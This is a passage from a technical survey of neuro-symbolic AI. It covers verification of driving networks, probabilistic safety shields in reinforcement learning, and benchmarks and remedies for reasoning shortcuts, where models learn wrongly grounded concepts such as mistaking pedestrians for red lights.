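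If the detector g never reported a pedestrian, the property would be true of every car, however badly it drove. If g reports a lamp post as a pedestrian, the verifier may reject a safe car for not braking. Errors that f and g share are the most dangerous, because the car then fails to brake in the cases that the property leaves out. Xie and colleagues therefore recommend training g on different data from f, preferably with a different architecture, and suggest that regulators could supply such networks as a reference.

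This advice matters for neuro-symbolic predictors because their concept extractor already has an output called "pedestrian" and could be used as g. A predictor that applies the stop rule brakes whenever that output is certain, so with this choice of g the property would follow from the rule and the proof would add nothing. A useful proof needs a detector whose meaning someone has established independently.

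### What has been verified so far

Xie and colleagues tested three kinds of property on small networks trained on handwritten digits and ten types of German traffic sign, but did not verify a driving network. The property closest to the pedestrian example requires the main network to assign a certain class whenever a specification network recognises it. For traffic signs, the images measured 16 × 16 pixels, the main network had three hidden layers of 12 neurons each, and the specification network had three hidden layers of five neurons each. The verifier was allowed up to 30 minutes for each of 2,200 problems.

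It proved this property for all the traffic-sign networks. On digits, it found counterexamples in every case but one, where it ran out of time. Xie and colleagues think the low resolution of the traffic signs explains the difference. Alternatively, such small specification networks may rarely have recognised their class, which would make the property easy to satisfy. The paper gives the size of these networks but not their accuracy.

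A specification network can also describe which inputs are realistic. Xie and colleagues used an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its training images and reproduces unfamiliar ones badly. When they restricted the search for counterexamples to images that the autoencoder reproduced well, the counterexamples looked like digits. Without the restriction, they were often random noise. Realistic counterexamples make a failed proof more useful to someone trying to fix a network.

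One obstacle is that few useful properties hold without exception. Morettin, Passerini and Sebastiani (2024), in *Probabilistic ML Verification via Weighted Model Integration*, replace "always" with a minimum probability k:

P(required output | condition on the input) ≥ k

In the brightness example, suppose the car brakes only above 0.7. The strict property now fails, because at 0.65 the detector reports a pedestrian and the car drives on. If every brightness is equally likely, the car brakes in 0.3/0.4 = 75% of the cases where the detector reports a pedestrian, so the property holds for k = 0.7 but not for k = 0.9. The method calculates such probabilities by integrating over the input regions where the conditions hold. It works for several kinds of model, including neural networks and random forests, and for properties such as fairness and robustness to noise. Morettin and colleagues say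 it remains difficult to apply to large systems.

The answer also depends on the assumed distribution of inputs. If most real pedestrians have a brightness between 0.6 and 0.7, the true figure is far below 75%.

In *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Verification*, Manginas, Manginas and colleagues (2025) verify the whole predictor, including its rules, but only for small changes to a given image. They compile the rules into a circuit, as DeepProbLog does, and attach it to the network. A verifier then passes ranges of values, instead of single numbers, through the combined system. Suppose the changes could move the probability of a red light between 0.7 and 0.95 and that of a pedestrian between 0.1 and 0.3. Under the simplified stop rule, the probability of "stop" then lies between 1 − 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.73 and 1 − 0.05 × 0.7 ≈ 0.97. Since it never falls below 0.5, the decision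 is robust to these changes.

For complicated rules, finding the exact range can require checking every combination of upper and lower limits, and each added concept doubles the number of combinations. The approximate method's range may be too wide but is never too narrow, so the method never verifies a fragile decision, though it may fail to verify a robust one. In a test on sums of five digits, it verified 76.7% of the examples, compared with 78.3% when an exact solver handled the rules. An exact verifier took 314 seconds per image on the digit network alone.

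Manginas and colleagues also applied the method to 240 × 320 colour frames from the ROAD-R videos. One network detected red lights and cars stopped in front, and another chose between braking and accelerating. The rule was to brake in either case. Verification took about 0.09 seconds per frame. Handling frames of this size is a large advance on the tiny images used in 2022, but the verification covers only images close to each frame, not all possible images.

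| Largest change to any pixel value | Frames verified |
|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 96.8% |
| 0.0001 | 82.6% |
| 0.0005 | 6.2% |
| 0.001 | 0% |

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is common, the smallest change that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record is about 0.004, so none of these guarantees would cover any 8-bit image other than the original. The loose ranges may be part of the problem, and Manginas and colleagues expect networks trained with verification in mind to tolerate larger changes.

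Robustness also doesn't guarantee correct grounding. The stop-rule calculation gives similar results even if the model has confused pedestrians with red lights. In the ROAD-R test, both networks learned from annotated labels, so their concepts probably had roughly the right meaning. But the rule compares the networks only with each other, so if the detector misses a red light and the other network accelerates, their outputs are consistent and the frame can pass.

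### Probabilistic logic shields

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring rewards. Its policy gives the probability of each action in each situation. Earlier shields accepted or rejected each action outright, which requires certainty about whether the action is safe. Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, instead change the probabilities:

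new P(action) = P(safe | action) × old P(action) / Σ P(safe | a) × old P(a), summed over all actions a

A neural network estimates facts such as "there is an obstacle in front", and a program in ProbLog, the language DeepProbLog is built on, uses them to calculate the probability that each action is safe.

Suppose a car's policy is to drive on with probability 0.8 and brake with probability 0.2. The detector gives a 0.9 chance that a pedestrian is in the way. Under the rules, driving on is unsafe if a pedestrian is in the way, and braking is always safe, so driving on is safe with probability 0.1. Multiplying each action's probability by its chance of being safe gives 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 for driving on and 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 for braking. Dividing each product by their sum, 0.28, gives a 29% chance of driving on and a 71% chance of braking.

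A detector that mistakes pedestrians for red lights might give "pedestrian" a probability of only 0.2. The products become 0.64 and 0.2, and the car drives on with probability 0.76, almost as often as without a shield. The shield estimates that the car's choice is safe with probability 0.85, but if the pedestrian is there, the true probability is 0.24.

Yang and colleagues prove that a shielded policy is always at least as safe as the original, but the proof uses the estimated probabilities of safety and does not apply if these are wrong. In one of the paper's small programs, for example, a ghost may be to the left of the agent (probability 0.8) or to the right (0.1), and moving towards a ghost causes a crash.

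| Action | Original policy | Estimated safety | Shielded policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.20 | 1.0 | 0.40 |
| Move left | 0.60 | 0.2 | 0.24 |
| Move right | 0.20 | 0.9 | 0.36 |

If the estimates are right, the shield raises the chance of a safe action from 50% to 77%. But a wrongly grounded shield can be worse than none. If the detector has swapped left and right, the ghost is really to the right with probability 0.8 and to the left with probability 0.1. The original policy is then safe 78% of the time, and the shield lowers this to 69% by steering the agent towards the ghost.

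### Safety and reward in the experiments

Yang and colleagues tested their method in three simple games, each with two versions. In Stars, the agent collects stars and avoids fires. Pacman replaces the fires with moving ghosts. In Car Racing, the agent has to stay off the grass. They applied the shield and also added a training penalty for policies that the program rated unsafe. They compared their agent with an unshielded one and with one whose shield rejects actions. The detectors were neural networks with over 99% accuracy.

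The table lists violations first and reward second, both on scales that differ between games. In the first version of Pacman, for example, a violation value of 1 stands for 7,000 violations. Violation counts cover all of training.

| Game | No shield | Rejecting shield, noisy detectors | Probabilistic shield, noisy detectors | Probabilistic shield, perfect detectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stars 1 | 0.90 / 0.68 | 0.00 / 0.61 | 0.01 / 0.74 | 0.00 / 0.71 |
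| Stars 2 | 0.89 / 0.50 | 0.59 / 0.43 | 0.35 / 0.46 | 0.42 / 0.44 |
| Pacman 1 | 0.92 / 0.74 | 0.72 / 0.71 | 0.65 / 0.71 | 0.65 / 0.85 |
| Pacman 2 | 0.82 / 0.56 | 0.67 / 0.46 | 0.59 / 0.62 | 0.58 / 0.59 |
| Car Racing 1 | 0.60 / 0.77 | 0.82 / 0.83 | 0.18 / 0.83 | 0.21 / 0.62 |
| Car Racing 2 | 0.55 / 0.58 | 0.51 / 0.67 | 0.17 / 0.74 | 0.17 / 0.65 |

The probabilistic shield reduced violations in all six cases, and with noisy detectors the shielded agent also earned more reward than the unshielded one in four of them. A shielded agent can still be unsafe, however. In Pacman 1, the remaining violation figure of 0.65 amounts to about 4,550 violations during training.

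Some of these violations would occur even with perfect detectors. In Car Racing, the rules cover the location of the grass but not the car's speed, and with perfect detectors the rejecting shield caused more violations than no shield on both tracks (0.84 and 0.67). In Pacman, danger can lie several moves ahead. In a separate test, looking one step ahead gave 0.82 violations, two steps 0.65 and three steps 0.57. The compiled program grew from 116 elements for one step to 373,676 for four, and evaluating the four-step program once took 27 seconds. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026), which builds on these shields, also notes that an exact program for looking several steps ahead may be cumbersome to write.

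Detector noise made little difference to the probabilistic shield, partly because it can use uncertain readings directly. A rejecting shield has to round them, so it treats a 0.4 chance of fire as no fire. But these detectors were right more than 99% of the time, and they had learned from generated images in which the position of every fire or patch of grass was known. Yang and colleagues therefore tested small, occasional errors, but not a detector that is consistently wrong, such as one that swaps left and right.

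They also kept the detectors fixed while the agent learned, although the method allows training them through the shield. This was probably wise, because the training penalty is −ln P(safe), and a detector can reduce it to zero by never reporting danger. DeepProbLog once satisfied an addition rule in a similar way, by classifying every digit as 0.

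## Testing, preventing and flagging wrongly learned concepts

Reused extractors, verified cars and safety shields all depend on the "pedestrian" output responding to pedestrians. Engineers can check before training whether a task allows shortcuts, change the training to rule them out, or build a model that flags its doubtful concepts. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) introduced rsbench, which provides tasks, metrics and a counting program for measuring the problem. Later work on all three approaches has used its tasks.

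### The rsbench tasks

rsbench has eight tasks. All of them allow reasoning shortcuts, and all come with the true concepts, so researchers can check what a model has learned.

Three tasks use handwritten digits. MNAdd-Half and MNAdd-EvenOdd are digit-addition tasks with most pairs left out of training. In MNMath, the model predicts the results of several equations at once. For images of 2, 2, 3 and 4, for example, the equations might be "twice the first digit plus the second" and "the third plus the fourth", with the labels 6 and 7. A model that reads every 3 as a 4 and every 4 as a 3 still predicts both labels correctly.

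Another three tasks test logic. In MNLogic, the images show zeros and ones, and the label is the value of a randomly generated formula. Kand-Logic uses several pictures in the style of Wassily Kandinsky, each containing three coloured objects. The answer is "yes" if the pictures share a pattern, for example if every picture has exactly two objects of the same colour, or if every picture has exactly two of the same shape. The rule treats colour and shape alike, so a model can swap the two without changing any answer. In CLE4EVR, the task is to decide whether two objects in a computer-generated scene have the same shape and colour.

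The last two tasks are BDD-OIA and SDD-OIA, a synthetic version of BDD-OIA with the same actions, concepts and default rules. The SDD-OIA generator picks an action, then a set of concepts that leads to it, and then renders a traffic scene with those concepts. Researchers can therefore decide which combinations appear in training and which appear only in the test. The other tasks have similar generators, except BDD-OIA, which consists of real photographs.

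### Label scores and concept scores

Besides the usual scores, rsbench measures concept collapse:

collapse = 1 − (number of concept values the model predicts) / (number of possible values)

A digit recogniser that only ever answers 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 has a collapse of 0.5. The metric does not detect shortcuts that rename concepts without merging them, so a model that reads every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0 has a collapse of zero. A value counts as used even if the model predicts it only once.

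Bortolotti and colleagues tested five models on one task from each group. They gave the concept bottleneck model 100 examples of annotated concepts for the digits, 20 for Kand-Logic and about 700 for SDD-OIA. The other models learned from labels alone. CLIP is a pretrained model that links images to text. The table gives F1 scores on a scale of 0 to 100, first for labels and then for concepts.

| Model | MNAdd-EvenOdd | Kand-Logic | SDD-OIA |
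|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 94 / 6 | 87 / 25 | 80 / 49 |
| Logic Tensor Network | 66 / 5 | 77 / 35 | 82 / 46 |
| Concept bottleneck | 89 / 44 | 36 / 59 | 60 / 61 |
| Ordinary network | 57 / 7 | 72 / 33 | 93 / 44 |
| CLIP | 62 / 4 | 99 / 32 | 90 / 43 |

No model scored well on both. The bottleneck model learned the best concepts on every task because of its annotations, but its simple inference layer could not express the rules of the last two tasks. The ordinary network and CLIP have no concept outputs, so the experimenters had to search their internal values for directions that matched each concept. That search adds noise, which may explain part of their low concept scores.

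DeepProbLog had a collapse of 0.61 on the digits, so it used fewer than half of them. Although the Logic Tensor Network had no collapse on Kand-Logic, it scored only 35 on concepts, so it used every concept but often the wrong one.

SDD-OIA also made it possible to test the ambulance scenario that Marconato and colleagues had imagined in 2023. The models trained on ordinary traffic rules and were then tested with an emergency exception for red lights. DeepProbLog's action score fell from 80 to 62 and the Logic Tensor Network's from 82 to 72. This confirms that concepts which work under one set of traffic rules can fail under another, though the averages do not show how often the ambulance would have driven at a pedestrian. The ordinary network fell from 93 to 47, but CLIP fell only from 90 to 81 despite its poor concept score. These last two models have no written rules to replace, so their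 results are harder to interpret.

### Counting shortcuts before training

The countrss program in rsbench counts the shortcuts of a task without training a model. It represents each possible mapping from true to predicted concepts as a grid of zeros and ones. It then writes a logical formula that is true only when every training example keeps its correct label. Each solution of the formula is one mapping, and existing solvers can count them quickly. For large tasks, countrss uses a solver that estimates the number, with a guaranteed margin of error at a chosen level of confidence.

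Bortolotti and colleagues give the counts for three-bit AND and XOR. AND is true if all three bits are 1, and XOR is true if an odd number of them are 1.

| Training data | AND | XOR |
|---|---|---|
| All eight combinations | 6 | 24 |
| One example with label 1 | 48 | 192 |
| One example with label 0 | 336 | 192 |

These numbers come from counting mappings. The model can assign the three images to its three outputs in six orders, and it can keep each bit, flip it, always output 0 or always output 1, which gives 6 × 4³ = 384 mappings. One XOR example rules out half of them. With all eight combinations, AND permits only the six orders. XOR also permits flipping any two bits, so each order has four variants, which makes 6 × 4 = 24. Each cell includes the correct mapping, so with full data there are 5 shortcuts for AND and 23 for XOR.

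Countrss counts only mappings in which each predicted bit depends on one true bit. An unrestricted extractor has 4⁴ × 4⁴ = 65,536 mappings that fit the XOR labels, so Countrss would undercount the mappings for a network that processes the whole input at once. It also cannot handle BDD-OIA, which does not meet the assumptions of the counting formula from digit addition.

### Certifying that a task has no shortcuts

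An engineer may only need to know whether any shortcut exists. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) treats this as a constraint problem. Its procedure lists the network's outputs and possible concept values, adds the rules as constraints, and checks that the intended reading satisfies them. It then excludes that reading and uses a logic solver to search for another. If the solver proves that none exists, the procedure certifies the task as free of shortcuts.

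In MNAdd-Half, for example, the digits run from 0 to 4 and the training sums are 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3 and 2 + 4. The first two sums fix 0 and 1. If the model reads a 2 as a, it must read a 3 as 5 − a and a 4 as 6 − a, which works for a = 2, 3 or 4. The correct reading is a = 2, and the other two are shortcuts. With a = 3, the digits 2 and 4 get the same value, and with a = 4, the digits 1 and 3 do. Requiring every digit to have its own value rules out both shortcuts.

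By default, the procedure requires different concepts to have different values, so it certifies MNAdd-Half as free of shortcuts. Takemura and colleagues argue that any certificate obtained under this restriction also holds without it, but MNAdd-Half is a counterexample. This matters in practice because real networks often merge concepts, as DeepProbLog did on MNAdd-EvenOdd. The paper also provides a version without the restriction, which engineers should use instead.

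| Task | Network outputs | Shortcuts | Shortcuts that keep concepts apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| XOR of two bits | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| MNAdd-Half | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| MNAdd-EvenOdd | 10 | 35 | 1 |
| MNMath | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| CLE4EVR | 8 | At least 10,000 | 5,759 |
| Kand-Logic (reduced) | 8 | At least 10,000 | 3,455 |
| BDD-OIA | 21 | At least 10,000 | At least 10,000 |
| SDD-OIA | 21 | At least 10,000 | At least 10,000 |

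Each analysis took about half a second or less, although the problem is coNP-complete and no known method is fast on every task. For the last four tasks, the experimenters used only two to eight invented training examples. Adding examples can only remove shortcuts, so the real datasets may allow fewer shortcuts.

Checking only whether two values can trade places can miss shortcuts. Suppose there are three values, 0, 1 and 2, and the rules require each output to be one more than the previous one, with 0 following 2. The outputs can then be (0, 1, 2), (1, 2, 0) or (2, 0, 1). Swapping any two values breaks a rule, but shifting every value by one or two steps in the cycle does not, so two shortcuts remain.

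A certificate also assumes that the network reads a given concept the same way wherever it occurs. It does not cover a network that reads a 4 correctly next to a 5 but wrongly next to a 3.

### Changing the rules

The counting formula suggests intervening on the rules, the training examples, the training objective or the extractor. Adding examples of missing combinations worked for digits, but engineers can't always collect such examples.

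A shortcut exists because the rules treat some concepts alike, so one remedy is to add a rule that distinguishes them. In their survey, Marconato and colleagues suggest adding a traffic rule that a light is never red and green at once. A model that reports a red light for every pedestrian would break this rule whenever someone crosses in front of a green light. In the stop task with three concepts, the rule leaves six possible scenes, four for "stop" and two for "go". This reduces the number of shortcuts for an unrestricted extractor from 186,623 to 4⁴ × 2² − 1 = 1,023. One of the remaining shortcuts still mistakes a pedestrian for a red light, but only when no green light is visible.

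Adding a rule requires no annotation, but someone has to find a suitable one, and the training scenes must include cases where it matters. Digit addition cannot be given another rule without becoming a different task. The survey lists no experiments with this remedy.

Multi-task training also adds rules, since one extractor must satisfy every task's rules. It requires extra labels but no annotated concepts. On digits, training on sums and products together worked very well, though the method can still fail to prevent concept swaps that leave all the labels unchanged. For driving, it is harder to think of a second task that people would naturally label and that distinguishes pedestrians from red lights.

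Song and Hoehndorf instead use soft rules, as in the amber-light example. Each combination of concepts gets a weight, and training maximises

P(label) = weighted probability of the combinations that give the label / weighted probability of all combinations

Suppose the first digit in each training pair is never larger than the second, and a network that takes both images as input gives 4 and 5 equal probability for each. Training on the sum, 9, alone pushes the network equally towards (4, 5) and (5, 4). Adding a soft rule that gives pairs with the larger digit first a weight of 0.14 makes training push it towards (4, 5).

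But if the network already gives (5, 4) a probability of 1, the weight appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels. The label then also has a probability of 1, and nothing corrects the mistake. A soft rule can therefore guide a network away from a shortcut only while the network still gives some probability to other concepts.

The table gives the concept F1 scores from their experiments. The driving task is a version of BDD-OIA with six concepts and a single choice between stopping and moving forward.

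| Training | Digit addition | BDD-OIA, six concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic probabilistic layer, no added rules | 21.3 | 27.9 |
| Added rules, hard | 26.7 | 33.0 |
| Added rules, soft | 49.8 | 36.2 |
| All concepts annotated | 99.1 | 45.6 |

On the driving task, the soft rules scored about three points higher than the hard ones. Action accuracy was between 76.6% and 77.0% for all four, so it could not have revealed this difference.

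The large gain on digits depended on information about their order, and without it the score fell to 26.0. When the model could also use the rules to choose the most probable digits for its predicted sum, the score with soft rules rose to 91.5, and nine out of ten runs came close to the correct reading. But a shared extractor that processes each digit separately has no shortcuts on this task, so the experiment is better as evidence of how soft rules work than as a reason to use them here.

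Randomly deleting some of the soft rules gradually reduced the concept score. But soft rules can also do harm. When Song and Hoehndorf added a false rule that favoured a shortcut, the model's choice of digits shifted towards that shortcut as the rule's weight increased.

### Changing what training rewards

Concept supervision, the most direct and most expensive remedy, adds a penalty for every annotated concept that the model gets wrong. On the full BDD-OIA task, it raised DeepProbLog's concept score by 21 points.

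Even annotating every concept in the training images may not be enough if the images cover few combinations of concepts. There are more than two million combinations of 21 yes-or-no concepts, and a flexible extractor can learn the annotated ones and get the others wrong. In Song and Hoehndorf's experiments, a model trained with every digit annotated scored 99.1 on full digit addition but 70.3 on MNAdd-Half, where training covers 7 of the 25 digit pairs.

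Prototypes need far fewer annotations. In the method of Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), as Marconato and colleagues describe it, someone labels a few examples of each concept. The network converts each example into a list of numbers, and the average of these lists becomes the concept's prototype. The closer a new input is to a prototype, the more probable that concept is. If an input lies at distance 1 from the prototype for "4" and distance 2 from the prototype for "9", the only two options, a common formula gives "4" a probability of e⁻¹ / (e⁻¹ + e⁻²), or 73%. An extra training term requires the network to classify the labelled examples correctly by their distances to the prototypes.

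If the concepts form separate clusters, one labelled example of each reduces the number of deterministic shortcuts as much as full concept supervision would. According to the survey, prototypes removed every shortcut in tests on digits, Kandinsky patterns and CLEVR-style scenes, but not on BDD-OIA. One likely reason is that its street scenes contain many concepts at once. An image with a pedestrian and a red light doesn't belong to a single cluster, and a pedestrian prototype made from whole images could also capture the pavement or the time of day.

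Reconstruction, which requires no annotation, adds a second network that must redraw the input from the predicted concepts. If the model reads both 2 and 5 as 4, the predicted concept doesn't determine which digit to draw, and the penalty for a bad drawing discourages merging the two. It doesn't discourage wrong readings that keep the digits distinct. In the toy example with 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, reconstruction rules out 24 of the 59 wrong readings. The survey's own example of a wrong reading is among the 35 that remain.

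The second network also makes training slower and harder, and it works only if each concept has a distinct appearance. To redraw a pedestrian from a dashcam image, the model would first need to separate the pedestrian from the background. Contrastive learning has a similar effect on mergers and is easier to set up, but it comes with no guarantee. It also requires altered images that keep their meaning, and rotating a digit may change its meaning.

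The method that takes the least effort is to add an entropy term, which rewards the model for using all its concepts about equally often across a batch of images. On BDD-OIA, it raised DeepProbLog's concept score by about nine points without any annotation, which is a useful gain. However, it does not prevent the model from swapping concepts. A model that labels every pedestrian a red light and every red light a pedestrian still uses both concepts, and may even score better on the entropy term than a correct model if concepts do not appear equally often in real scenes.

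Marconato and colleagues warn that combining methods does not always help. Smoothing, which stops a model from becoming too certain of any concept, conflicts with annotation and reconstruction, which reward definite answers.

### Changing what the extractor can see

An extractor that processes each object separately can also rule out shortcuts, because it cannot attribute one object's concepts to another. Separate processing eliminated the shortcuts on digit addition and three-bit XOR with complete data. The method needs no annotated concepts when the objects are given as separate images, and the network has less to learn because it uses the same weights for every object.

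Processing objects separately does not prevent shortcuts in which the model misreads every object in the same way, such as flipping both bits when computing their XOR. For street scenes, it also depends on an object detector, whose errors become part of the training data.

None of the ten methods in the survey's table is credited with removing every shortcut on BDD-OIA, the driving task. Concept supervision, prototypes, abductive training and the entropy term all left some shortcuts in place. Nobody had evaluated the other six methods on this task, including multi-task training, reconstruction and separate processing. Concept supervision did improve the concepts considerably, but an engineer who needs reliable reasons for a car's decisions should expect some wrong concepts to remain.

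### Why independent probabilities hide doubt

If some shortcuts are unavoidable, the model could at least give uncertain predictions for the concepts they affect. In *Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models*, van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025) use the XOR of two bits to explain why most predictors cannot do this.

The input shows a 1 and a 0, and the label is 1 because the bits differ. Training on labels cannot distinguish a correct model from one that flips both bits. A model aware of this would answer "either (1, 0) or (0, 1)", with a probability of 0.5 for each. Most predictors, however, give each concept its own probability and multiply them. If p is the probability that the first bit is 1 and q the probability that the second is, then

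P(label = 1) = p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q

With p = q = 0.5, the combinations (0, 0) and (1, 1) also get a probability of 0.25 each, so the label's probability falls to 0.5 and the loss rises from zero to 0.69. The label's probability reaches 1 only at p = 1, q = 0 or at p = 0, q = 1. Training therefore pushes the model towards complete certainty in one of these two readings, but the labels don't indicate which one is correct.

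Researchers disagree about how much this matters. According to Marconato and colleagues, earlier work by van Krieken and others proved that independent probabilities prevent this kind of awareness for most sets of rules. Faronius and Zuidberg Dos Martires (2025) reply in *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI* that the preference for a single solution comes from applying neuro-symbolic methods improperly, not from independence. Their argument about the cause doesn't change the fact that, in the XOR example, no choice of p and q can express "either (1, 0) or (0, 1)". This limit doesn't affect someone who only wants correct labels, but it is a problem when a person or another program relies on the model's confidence in its concepts.

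### BEARS

BEARS, a 2024 method by Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues, trains several extractors, each of which still uses independent probabilities. Suppose one extractor outputs (1, 0) for the two bits, another outputs (0, 1), and both predict the label perfectly. Their average gives each of these pairs a probability of 0.5 and gives (0, 0) and (1, 1) a probability of zero. No single extractor could represent this distribution, because it treats the bits as independent.

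Ordinary training might lead every extractor to the same shortcut, such as reading a 4 as a 9. BEARS therefore adds a term that rewards disagreement between extractors about concepts while they all still fit the labels, and another that spreads out the predictions. On a driving task, one extractor might report pedestrians as red lights and another the reverse, so their averaged prediction has low confidence for both concepts. If the rules and data determine what "green light" means, all the extractors have to agree on it, and the averaged prediction keeps its high confidence.

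Marconato and colleagues report that five to ten extractors are enough in practice. Disagreement between them is a warning that an engineer can obtain without annotations, but agreement does not prove the concepts correct, because the extractors may still have missed a shortcut.

Song and Hoehndorf ran BEARS with three extractors and with one. They measured calibration error, the average gap between how confident a model is and how often it is right. A model that is 90% confident but right 60% of the time has a gap of 0.30.

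| Task | Calibration error, one extractor | Calibration error, three | Concept F1, one extractor | Concept F1, three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BDD-OIA, six concepts | 0.326 | 0.184 | 33.0 | 29.1 |
| Digit addition | 0.170 | 0.112 | 21.2 | 24.0 |
| MNAdd-Half | 0.233 | 0.118 | 27.1 | 29.6 |
| MNLogic, three bits | 0.143 | 0.177 | 72.8 | 52.1 |

On the first three tasks, the larger ensemble was much better calibrated, but its concepts were hardly better, and on BDD-OIA they were slightly worse. This is expected of a method meant to reveal uncertainty. On MNLogic, it did worse on both measures, though the single extractor's results varied widely between runs. A competing group ran these tests with fewer extractors than recommended, so the results may understate what BEARS can do. On the driving task, a calibration error of 0.184 is also still too high to trust the probabilities as stated. Annotating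 every concept reduced it to 0.126.

### Neurosymbolic diffusion models

A neurosymbolic diffusion model needs only one extractor. It starts with every concept replaced by a placeholder called a mask and reveals the concepts over several steps. At each step, the network predicts the remaining concepts from the image and the concepts already revealed.

For the two bits, the network might first give each bit a probability of 0.5 and reveal the first one as 1. At the next step, given that 1, it can predict with certainty that the second bit is 0. If the first bit had been 0, it would predict a 1. Repeated runs therefore produce (1, 0) half the time and (0, 1) the other half. The probabilities within each step are still independent, so existing methods for calculating with rules still work. But the model must not reveal both bits in the same step, or it will sometimes produce (0, 0) or (1, 1).

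Such a model normally trains on complete examples by learning to fill in hidden parts. Here the concepts have no annotations, so the model generates candidate concepts that agree with the known label under the rules. The training objective then combines three terms. The first rewards restoring hidden parts of a candidate, the second rewards predicting the label from a partly hidden candidate, and the third encourages variety among the candidates. Without the third term, the model could converge on one interpretation and lose the ability to represent uncertainty.

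Generating candidates that satisfy the rules is NP-hard in general, so large tasks need either a compact form of the rules or an approximation. Van Krieken and colleagues report the best accuracy among neuro-symbolic predictors and strong calibration on synthetic and driving tasks, and good results on large path-planning maps. According to Marconato and colleagues, diffusion models match or improve on BEARS in calibration and in concept accuracy on out-of-distribution inputs. Engineers also don't have to choose the number of extractors for diffusion models, although each prediction takes several steps.

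### Choosing what to annotate

If a model's uncertainty estimates show which concepts are doubtful, people can annotate those first. This strategy, called active learning, works poorly with ordinary predictors because they assign high confidence to wrong concepts too. Marconato and colleagues report that annotating the concepts with the highest uncertainty under BEARS corrects shortcuts with fewer annotations than selecting concepts by an ordinary predictor's confidence.

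Takemura and colleagues calculate how much targeted questions could save in the best and worst cases. Suppose a model has to read four kinds of digit, 0 to 3, each with its own value, and knows only that 0 + 3 = 3 and 1 + 2 = 3. Eight readings fit. Learning the correct value for images of 0 leaves two readings, and learning the value for images of 1 leaves only the correct one. Two questions are therefore enough for four digits. In general, with k shortcuts and r possible values, the number of questions is at least

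log(k + 1) / log(r), rounded up

and at most the number of outputs on which the readings disagree. For BDD-OIA, with 21 outputs, 21 concept names and at least 10,000 shortcuts, the minimum is at least 4 and the maximum is 21, so the theory alone doesn't show whether targeting would save much.

In their experiments, a simple procedure finds a shortcut, fixes the meaning of one output that the shortcut gets wrong, and repeats until no shortcut remains. It needed to fix only one output in each of three digit tasks (the XOR of two bits, MNAdd-Half and MNMath) and two of ten in MNAdd-EvenOdd, presumably one even digit and one odd. But it had to fix all 21 outputs on BDD-OIA and all eight on Kand-Logic.

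These results may be too pessimistic, because the experimenters used very few training examples for those two tasks and the procedure does not look for the smallest set of outputs. The procedure also failed on SDD-OIA and CLE4EVR within 100 steps. Takemura and colleagues attribute the failure on SDD-OIA to weak constraints, but each step should fix an output that was not fixed before, so 21 steps should be enough. The implementation may be the cause.

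An output's meaning is also easier to specify in a constraint solver than in a neural network. In the earlier experiments with coins and digits, a few annotated examples were almost enough to specify it. But a few annotated examples of pedestrians in daylight may not determine how the same output responds to a cyclist or to a pedestrian at night.

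## Taking concepts from pretrained vision-language models

A pretrained vision-language model has learned from large collections of images and text, which probably included pedestrians both by day and at night. If it can recognise a concept from its name, engineers may not need to annotate examples. The model also links the word "pedestrian" to whatever tends to appear in images that people describe with that word, whereas a predictor trained only on driving actions can link it to anything that makes the car stop at the right times.

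### Annotators and extractors

Engineers can use a pretrained model to label the concepts in the training images once, then train a smaller extractor on those labels. The finished system runs without the pretrained model, so it is fast, but the extractor also learns the pretrained model's mistakes. Alternatively, the pretrained model can extract the concepts from every new input itself, and rules, a program or learned weights then use them to make the prediction. Each prediction takes more computation, but an engineer can add a concept just by naming it.

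Models also report concepts in different ways. CLIP turns an image and a phrase such as "striped breast" into two lists of numbers, and the cosine similarity between them is the concept's score. LLaVA answers yes-or-no questions about an image. Grounding DINO draws a box around whatever matches a phrase, so an engineer can check where it found the concept.

### How well pretrained models annotate

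*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* compared these three models with human annotators in 2025, using three datasets. CUB is the set of bird photographs. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities, with 39 concepts such as hair colour and glasses, and the label is gender. Shapes3d contains computer-generated images of simple objects, with 42 concepts, and the label is whether the object is a red pill. The table gives precision (how often the model's answers were right) followed by recall (how many of the annotated cases it caught), both as percentages.

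| Annotator | Shapes3d | CelebA | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 32 / 30 | 58 / 65 | 53 / 58 |
| Grounding DINO | 18 / 64 | 56 / 54 | 97 / 90 |
| LLaVA | 13 / 13 | 69 / 67 | 92 / 66 |

All three models did worst on Shapes3d, whose images look the easiest. The models' training images must have included ordinary colours and shapes, so the paper suggests that the dataset's artificial scenes are too unlike those images. No model was best on all three datasets, so an engineer would need some human annotations just to choose between them.

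LLaVA's result on birds is also less impressive than it looks, because each question began with the class of the image, which for CUB is the species. A model that has learned what a species usually looks like could answer from the name without using the photograph. CUB's reference annotations are majority votes for each species, so such answers would often count as correct.

### Good labels from poor concepts

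*Concepts Worth Having* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, tested three bottleneck models that take their concepts from pretrained models. LaBo uses CLIP as the concept extractor. LF-CBM trains an extractor to reproduce CLIP's scores, and VLG-CBM trains one on Grounding DINO's annotations. All three then learn the weights that turn concepts into labels. The table gives F1 scores on a scale of 0 to 100, first for labels and then for concepts.

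| Source of the concepts | Shapes3d | CelebA | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, all training images | 99 / 99 | 96 / 77 | 69 / 86 |
| CLIP as extractor (LaBo) | 76 / 56 | 98 / 55 | 27 / 56 |
| CLIP as annotator (LF-CBM) | 96 / 57 | 99 / 58 | 67 / 48 |
| Grounding DINO as annotator (VLG-CBM) | 49 / 54 | 98 / 54 | 60 / 79 |
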